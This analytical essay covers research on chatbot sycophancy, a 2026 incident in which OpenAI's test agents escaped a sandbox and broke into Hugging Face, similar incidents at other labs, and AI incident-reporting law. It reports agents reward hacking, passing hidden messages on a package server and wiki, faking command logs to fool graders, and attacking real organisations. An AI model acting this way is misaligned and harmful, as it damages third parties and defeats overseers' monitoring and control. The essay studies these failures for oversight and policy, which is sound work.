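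Newer models still have the fault. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 390 simulated conversations in which a user pushed for agreement or praise. Grok 4.6 failed least often, in 26 percent of conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was next at 27 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed most often, at 64 percent. These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers wrote the conversations to be difficult and favoured ones that another model had failed.

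In 94 percent of the failures the judges cited, the sycophancy came after the first reply. Each conversation had five user messages and five replies, so Microsoft's original five-turn cap on Bing wouldn't have prevented this kind of failure, even if it had become an industry standard.

Pulipaka and colleagues then added an instruction to put accuracy first. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27 percent to 3 percent, and Gemini's from 64 percent to 7 percent. But the models also became colder. On a separate set of 110 conversations, the share in which Gemini ignored, distorted or dismissed what the user had shared rose from 5.5 percent to 42 percent. A company that measured only sycophancy would have considered the change a success. A third prompt, which also asked for warmth, cut sycophancy by about half or more in four models without making them colder, though the researchers had tuned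 that prompt to their own scoring rules.

Studies that compare models over time don't show a steady decline. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored Google's models from 1 to 5 and found almost the same sycophancy in Gemini 2.0 Flash (1.43) and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview (1.42), with a sharp increase in the generation between them. Anthropic's own audit, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports, shows a modest improvement from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 to 10. Since 1 is the lowest possible score, that removes

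(1.77 − 1.60) ÷ (1.77 − 1) ≈ 22 percent

of the measured sycophancy.

These figures can't be combined into one trend, because each test defines sycophancy differently. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that two well-known tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. A developer could therefore choose the test on which its model looks best.

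The harm may also be smaller than people feared. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 people made decisions on matters such as investments and donations, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. Yet on average the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings, apparently because the chatbot also gave them useful information. Participants found a more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, so user ratings don't necessarily push chatbots towards flattery. The experiment didn't cover long conversations with someone in distress, where Kirgis and colleagues found the most worrying replies.

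Flattery has been hard to eliminate partly because it has more than one source. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) followed five families of models through their training. Even before they were trained as assistants, the models went along with wrong claims in questions. For the most part, they began abandoning their own correct answers under pressure only after assistant training. If GPT-4o is similar, OpenAI undid one bad change to the assistant training when it withdrew the update, but left the earlier tendency to go along with wrong claims in place.

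Sycophancy can also increase when a developer uses the same model in a new way. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models with software that lets a chatbot work through a task in several steps. Sycophancy rose by an average of 12.8 percentage points and accuracy fell by 6.3, so a model that had passed its tests as a chatbot would need to be tested again before a company used it as an agent.

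## What did OpenAI's early repairs miss before the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem three times since late May and had repaired some of what they found.

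The agents were taking an evaluation, a test of what a model can do. They worked in sandboxes, computer environments designed to keep what happens inside from affecting other systems. Many turned to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend.

This evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back hidden data as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. It didn't give the agents direct internet access or let them talk to each other. But they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a package server, an internal machine that fetched programs from the internet for them.

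### Three warnings

The trouble began in training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make the server contact the internet for them. OpenAI set out in its technical report on the incident what its staff noticed and when:

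| Date | What people noticed | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Agents scanning OpenAI's internal network and using the package server as a message board | On-call responders | Advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
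| 4–5 July | The package server had crashed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Security responders and the leaders in charge of incident response | Rebuilt the server, removed a shared login and blocked the route the agents had used |
| 19–20 July | Unusual use of internal logins, then a link to Hugging Face | Security staff, then the whole company | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

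OpenAI doesn't explain the advice of 27 June. An alert about hacking may not have seemed very alarming during a hacking test. But the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network, which wasn't a target of the test. They had also taken administrator control of the package server the day before, and they kept it for more than a week.

The people who handled the crash had the authority to stop the tests but lacked the most important information. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board or how significant it was that agents were communicating. A team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff had seen it in June. Nobody seems to have hidden anything, so this is close to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

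Those leaders could see that somebody had broken into a server, and they repaired it competently. They found the accounts the agents had created, closed the route the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, which made the repair look sound. Testing resumed on 7 July.

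Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet through it again. Later that day they had a new message board, this time using folder names as messages.

### The break-in

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins that people had accidentally exposed on the web, and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used logins like these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on dozens of its servers and copy four private collections of source code.

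Hugging Face detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attacker had touched its data. The alert on 19 July came from separate activity, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched the stolen ones.

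OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, but nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw agents on the message board. Whether this counts as a quick repair, and so as evidence for the correction argument, depends on which of those events one counts from.

### What training had rewarded

The repair of 5 July missed a second way out of the sandbox. The model behind most of the attack had also trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were open, and wiping the server deleted the agents' messages but not what the model had learned.

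OpenAI later searched its training records and found that it had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test, copied the original and got a high score. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded.

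This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents learned to send unauthorised messages partly from legitimate training in teamwork.

Impossible tasks made matters worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Compared with the other 700, an unsolved task was therefore

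(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board, so persistence, which OpenAI wants in a useful agent, helped cause the problem.

An experiment by the AI developer Anthropic supports the idea that rewarding cheating leads to worse behaviour. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. It misbehaved far less before that training. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause, and the experiment took place in simulated systems, so it can't show how much of OpenAI's incident came from training.

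OpenAI also had monitors that might have caught the agents. These are AI systems that read the reasoning its models write out as they work and check it for problems. The company was already using them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Some of the reasoning was very frank, and one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on.

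OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That's plausible, but the company made this estimate already knowing what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the alert worked but the evaluation continued.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

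METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help other agents. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, though some refused.

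The investigators also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they thought an automatic grader would also check how they had obtained it, so they went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about fooling the grader. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers.

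Some agents also learned to fake the record of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records contained faked commands, all of them small tests as far as METR could see. The agents were trying to deceive the grader and showed little sign of trying to deceive people, but faked commands would also mislead anyone who reads the logs to learn from the next incident.

METR acknowledges several limits to its work. There was too much material for the investigators to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule that out. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though METR says the text points out every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that its wish for companies to keep inviting investigators affected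 some of its decisions about wording and redaction.

The narrow scope of METR's investigation is the biggest limit on using it to judge OpenAI's repairs. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. METR didn't assess the May warnings, OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. So METR can tell us a lot about what the agents did, but the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

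### The same failure elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest of these runs dated from April. Anthropic hadn't noticed the intrusions, and neither had the two organisations it managed to reach.

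Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the test environment. Claude hadn't broken out of a sandbox. In one case it attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. An older model kept going after it recognised that a target was real, while the newest of the three stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that three cases aren't enough to show a trend.

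Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of such records after the tests. With six bad runs in 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had only a

1 − (1 − 6 ÷ 141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

chance of including even one, or about 1 in 25. Failures this rare are easy to miss unless somebody checks every run.

Anthropic's explanation changed within a month. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: they tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Fixing those faults requires much more than closing an internet connection.

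Meta told reporters about a similar incident, in which a mistake by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026). Irregular said it was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular (Willison, 2026). If the companies had found and shared the April case immediately, the later ones might not have happened.

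These cases count against the first premise of the correction argument, that people noticed the AI failures that have occurred since 2023. Nobody seems to have noticed for at least two months that models from Anthropic and Google had broken into real organisations, so a list of known AI failures drawn up in June 2026 would have included none of these break-ins.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its own incident much sooner. On 28 July its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI shut down the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

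AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It was still running these tests with open internet access several days after OpenAI announced its incident. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records in its review.

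### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first disabled the evaluation and locked away the model that had led the attack. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. It had also found that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, which required a pause under its own rules.

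A second pause, on training and testing the most capable models, lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. This related failure came after the company had spent weeks strengthening its sandboxes. More encouragingly, OpenAI stopped work this time, whereas in June it had let the tests continue.

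The responses differ in what they can fix:

| Response | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the package server in July | Symptom fix | Closed one route, and agents found another within two days |
| Locking away the model | Symptom fix | Removed one model, but not the training methods that produced it |
| The August and September pauses | Symptom fix | Prevented new incidents in the paused work and gave staff time for other repairs |
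| Stronger sandboxes with less internet access | Cause fix for weak containment | Makes many kinds of escape harder, including some nobody has tried |
| Training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Cause fix for the behaviour, if it works | Tries to remove the tendency itself |
| Wider monitoring of models' reasoning | Symptom fix for the behaviour | Catches it sooner without making models less inclined to it |
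| The 30-minute rule and clearer authority to stop a run | Organisational change | Makes it harder to let a serious alert pass |
| Safety cases | Organisational change | Require a written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use |

Fixing a symptom can still be worthwhile. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company that is rushing will be tempted to save that money, especially after a few months without an incident.

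Under the 30-minute rule, the most serious alerts go straight to staff on call. If they can't show within half an hour that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced the night before *Challenger* flew, when they had to show that the booster would fail. The rule might have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, but only if somebody had classed that alert as one of the most serious.

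A fast agent can also do a lot in the time OpenAI allows for a response, which is up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out and another 30 for people to judge it. On 11 July, agents took 26 minutes to go from first looking inside a Hugging Face server to posting working passwords on the board. OpenAI eventually wants to automate shutdowns for severe cases.

The changes to training matter most and are the hardest to check. OpenAI found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That is reassuring for customers, but it doesn't repair the training, just as the quick change to GPT-4o's prompt in 2025 didn't. Anthropic's experience shows how difficult it is to repair training. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the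 tasks. Its automatic checks had flagged some faulty tasks earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms.

A safety case can also be wrong. Thiokol's 1984 analysis of the O-rings was a written argument backed by test results too, so a safety case's reliability depends heavily on who reviews it and whether they can reject it.

OpenAI had already shown that it could learn from smaller failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the break-in, describes how the company paused internal access to a different long-running model after seeing failures that its tests had missed, then used those failures to build new tests. In that case, the people who saw the problem were evidently able to get the work stopped.

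### Was it simply negligence?

A security engineer could argue that the cause was neglect rather than drift, because OpenAI skipped precautions that were standard long before AI agents existed. It ran software that was good at hacking, with the usual filters off and with access to a server that could reach the internet. Many agents shared one login to that server, which wasn't built to keep its users apart. When intruders take administrator control of a system, a careful company finds out how they got in and what else they touched before resuming work. OpenAI restarted the tests within two days, using the same kind of agent that had just broken in.

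OpenAI concedes some of this, saying that the incident "should never have occurred" and that early signs should have led to a faster response. It could not have patched the flaws the agents used, because nobody had known about them. But it could have assumed that such flaws existed, since it was testing its agents' ability to find them.

Some critics also objected to OpenAI's account of the break-in. Its first statement described the test environment as highly isolated and didn't mention the warnings in May and June, though OpenAI may not yet have connected them to the break-in. Security expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Hutchins also pointed out that hacking is a crime only if somebody does it knowingly, which OpenAI might not have done.

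A company can be negligent and also have drifted, because negligence doesn't require anyone to know about the danger. Calling a company negligent means judging that it should have taken more care, while drift explains how sensible people come to take less. There is little evidence that OpenAI drifted in Vaughan's sense. The whole episode lasted about two months, and no known document shows OpenAI analysing the message board and declaring it acceptable, as NASA did with the burnt O-rings. The advice of 27 June comes closest, but that was one decision by on-call staff. AISI is a better example of drift, because it kept relying on an old judgement about risk after the models had changed.

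To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what the team in May reported and to whom, why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue, and whether anyone objected to restarting it on 7 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and the details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI has since published a great deal about what its agents did, but in August it was still reviewing how its staff had made those decisions.

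## Do AI incident-reporting rules create what aviation has?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six months after California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect, but the law didn't cover the break-in, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

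The gap comes from the law's definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
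2. A catastrophic risk results in harm. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaped control.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
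4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth kind of reportable incident comes closest to fitting, but METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. The first kind also leaves a gap, because stealing a copy of an entire model doesn't trigger a report unless someone is hurt.

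The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same definitions. The EU's AI Act instead requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
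|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
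| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

All three states also require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But as of December 2026, only the California and EU rules apply. California's maximum fine is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, while the EU's maximum is €300 million for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover.

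The White House has relied on voluntary commitments made in an accord signed on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those deadlines don't concern incident reports.

### The near misses that nobody has to report

A law like California's would not have required the United crew that narrowly missed a mountain in 1974 to report it, because nobody was hurt. Aviation's voluntary reporting system exists to collect reports of near misses like that one.

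There are plenty of similar incidents in AI. In May 2026 METR published details of 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox, faking results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Few would probably meet California's definition, because it mostly requires death, injury or enormous damage.

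The EU's rules are slightly broader. BCLP, a law firm, notes that the code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so they could have to report the theft of a model even if it injured nobody. The code also requires more information. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a company must analyse the root cause, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

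One case has already tested the European rules. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other, writing about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. OpenAI has also sent the Commission an incident report, the first of the new enforcement era, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

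The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent it promptly. It also isn't clear what deadline applied because, as The Next Web points out, the code sets no obvious time limit for a model that misbehaves without doing measurable harm. The EU's duties also begin only when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never released. California's law is better on this point because it covers models that a company uses only internally.

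These laws also depend on the company noticing the problem, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the one with the wiki. California also lets the public report incidents, but its emergency office doesn't have to review those reports, as it does with developers' reports.

### Admitting a mistake

A pilot who reports an honest mistake to NASA usually escapes a fine or suspension. The state AI laws instead protect whistleblowers who accuse their employer of wrongdoing. In California, a developer can't punish staff who manage the risk of critical incidents for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger to the public or a violation of the law. Large developers must also let those staff report concerns anonymously within the company, and must update them every month on the company's response.

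Illinois has similar rules. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Whistleblower protection is valuable when managers are hiding something, but that wasn't the main problem at OpenAI in June. On-call staff saw the message board and advised that the evaluation could continue. If one of them had later regretted that advice, no outside body could have taken a confidential account and promised immunity in return. The employee could have written to the state as a member of the public, but the law probably didn't cover the incident.

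Companies don't get immunity either. In Illinois the report goes to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the fines. The European Commission says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure companies somewhat, but the Commission both receives the reports and imposes the fines.

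*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. It finds that a single system rarely both holds companies accountable and helps people learn, because people won't volunteer information that could get them fined. Aviation avoids this problem by having several systems, some outside the regulator's control. So far, the AI laws have mainly created systems that hold companies accountable.

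### Who hears the warning?

NASA can turn a pilot's report into an alert to anyone able to fix the hazard. California's law keeps incident reports out of public records and lets officials pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It doesn't give officials a way to alert other AI companies. Those companies might learn something from the state's anonymised annual summary, but an incident from January could take a year to appear there.

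California will produce its first summary from January 2027, New York from January 2028, and Illinois by January 2029. Until then, the public has almost no reports to count. California's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no figures, and the only filing the Commission has publicly confirmed in this reporting is OpenAI's. A low count wouldn't mean much, because the laws exclude most near misses.

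None of the three states has created an investigator like the NTSB. Illinois comes closest with its annual audits, which start in 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. But the company chooses the auditor, who mainly checks whether the company has followed its own published safety framework and the law's transparency rules. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI followed its procedure on 27 June without asking why the agents had learned to leave each other notes.

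The European Commission has more power. Since August it can demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. But unlike the NTSB, it is also the regulator, so it might have to investigate its own rules.

### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, after seeing how aviation learned from its failures. The database collects public reports of harm from AI. McGregor expected companies and governments to add their own records, but eight years later most haven't. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames this largely on liability.

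Somebody who sues a company for damages has to show that its product caused harm. The company may have to hand over relevant internal documents, a process called discovery, and an honest account of what went wrong and why would help the other side's lawyers make their case. The risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting.

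Near misses should be easier to share than accidents, because without harm there is usually nothing to sue over. But if the same fault later hurts someone, the report could help show that the company knew about the danger. A lawyer might therefore advise the company against writing down the warnings that engineers most need to read.

McGregor proposes that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could help the company, but its competitors would learn nothing. The company's engineers might also receive a new rule without being told about the incident behind it, which would make the rule easier to drop when a deadline approaches.

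Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they used the agreement. According to the Mountain View Voice, a research group that studied 13 AI companies found that only three regularly produced incident reports.

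Governments have their own reasons for holding back. McGregor says they have long collected reports of security flaws because nearly everyone benefits, but winning support for a list of harms that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits is harder. McGregor therefore recommends starting with security incidents and expanding later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, similarly starts with common definitions and voluntary reporting.

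Starting with security is politically sensible, but a security reporting system might receive only the victim's account of a case like the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in was a security incident for Hugging Face but mainly a safety incident for OpenAI, whose own models did the damage. OpenAI might therefore not report it, even though it could explain the cause.

### What would come closer to aviation?

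One proposal is a confidential near-miss reporting system run by an agency that can't punish anyone. Wei and Heim call NASA's system the "gold standard" for this kind of reporting. They also warn that a regulator may not want to receive reports that make it look bad, which is another reason to have a different agency run the system. Since users, customers and other companies may each know part of what happened, several reporting channels might work better than one.

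A second proposal is an independent board that investigates serious incidents. Wei and Heim think the NTSB gets cooperation partly because it has no regulatory power and lets outside parties take part in its investigations, which gives those parties access to what it learns. An AI board would also need the legal power to obtain records, because otherwise a company could decide what to show it.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and commission deep investigations of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, the investigators should find out what the agents did, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators should also ask which training encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fix would remove the cause.

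To answer those questions, the researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A more thorough investigation would include removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR had much less access at OpenAI, where it studied a limited period and didn't assess the planned repairs.

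### Cost, secrecy and the missing definition

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then the developer might have replaced the model, and critics could say the findings came too late to justify the expense. That objection is weaker if the cause lies in training methods, because the next model may share them. A quick first report could also give other companies the basic facts while the investigation continues.

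The number of reports could be a bigger problem. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and break an instruction in one of every 10,000. If each of those cases counted as a near miss, the company would have to report

10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 365 = 365,000

of them a year, more than NASA's system received in its first 20 years. Software could sort through the AI reports, but somebody would still have to decide which ones mattered.

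Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of a break-in can teach attackers how to repeat it, and training data is commercially valuable. Illinois addresses this by letting companies require auditors to read documents on site without taking copies. Anonymity is harder to arrange than in aviation, where a report could come from any of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies train frontier models, so competitors might identify the company from the description of a fault.

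Finally, there is no common standard for what counts as an AI near miss. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition even of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Their working definition includes events that could have caused harm but didn't, though they admit that this definition may not be practical. People can reasonably disagree about how close an agent came to causing harm if it left its sandbox and did nothing else.

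This is a strong objection to fining companies for not reporting near misses, because companies need to know what the law requires. It is a much weaker objection to voluntary reports. The FAA had no agreed definition of a close encounter between a plane and a helicopter either, but pilots could still report one to NASA if they thought it was dangerous. In late May 2026, somebody at OpenAI could have reported that agents were leaving messages for each other on a package server, even if nobody had decided whether this was a near miss. Other companies could then have checked their own servers.

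## How strong is the comparison between AI developers and NASA?

The fullest case for the comparison comes from Barkett and colleagues, who believe that their September 2026 paper is the first sustained attempt to apply normalization of deviance to the companies building the most advanced AI. Their argument has three steps:

1. Four conditions preceded past disasters: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weak independent oversight.
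2. All four are present in AI development.
3. AI developers are therefore prone to the same drift.

False assurance from past success means treating the absence of a disaster as proof that the system is safe.

### Are the four conditions present?

Barkett and colleagues rely on three past disasters, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They use each one mainly to illustrate a different condition. Three Mile Island illustrates structural secrecy. Operators there routinely worked around small faults without reporting or analysing them, so the people who could have fixed the underlying problems never heard about them.

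These cases make it plausible that the four conditions contribute to disasters, but not that they usually lead to them. Air traffic control had few accidents despite decades of production pressure.

In AI development, production pressure is the easiest condition to establish, because the companies admit it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Barkett and colleagues go further, claiming that people who argue for caution at AI companies now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers had to. But the works they cite for this are mostly about AI races in general, and a theory about races can't show who had the burden of proof at a particular meeting.

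Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a good example of reliance on past success. Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models as evidence that its models are very unlikely to be hiding severe misalignment. But it also gives three other arguments, based on deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. It lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

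The clearest case of structural secrecy is OpenAI's, where the leaders who handled a crashed server in July 2026 didn't know what another team had seen in May. Barkett and colleagues also point to safety researchers who left OpenAI, such as Jan Leike, who complained in 2024 that the company was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. These departures are weaker evidence of secrecy, because if a researcher raises a concern, loses the argument and resigns, the managers have heard the warning and overruled it. That fits Perrow's explanation about power better. Public resignations also overrepresent critics, since people who are happy with their employer's safety work rarely resign to say so.

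Barkett and colleagues think the loss of independent oversight is perhaps the most advanced of the four conditions. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing's staff did most of the certification work on the MAX. But the paper's word, "erosion", doesn't fit well, because AI companies never had a strong regulator to lose. Outside oversight has grown since 2025, though from very little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

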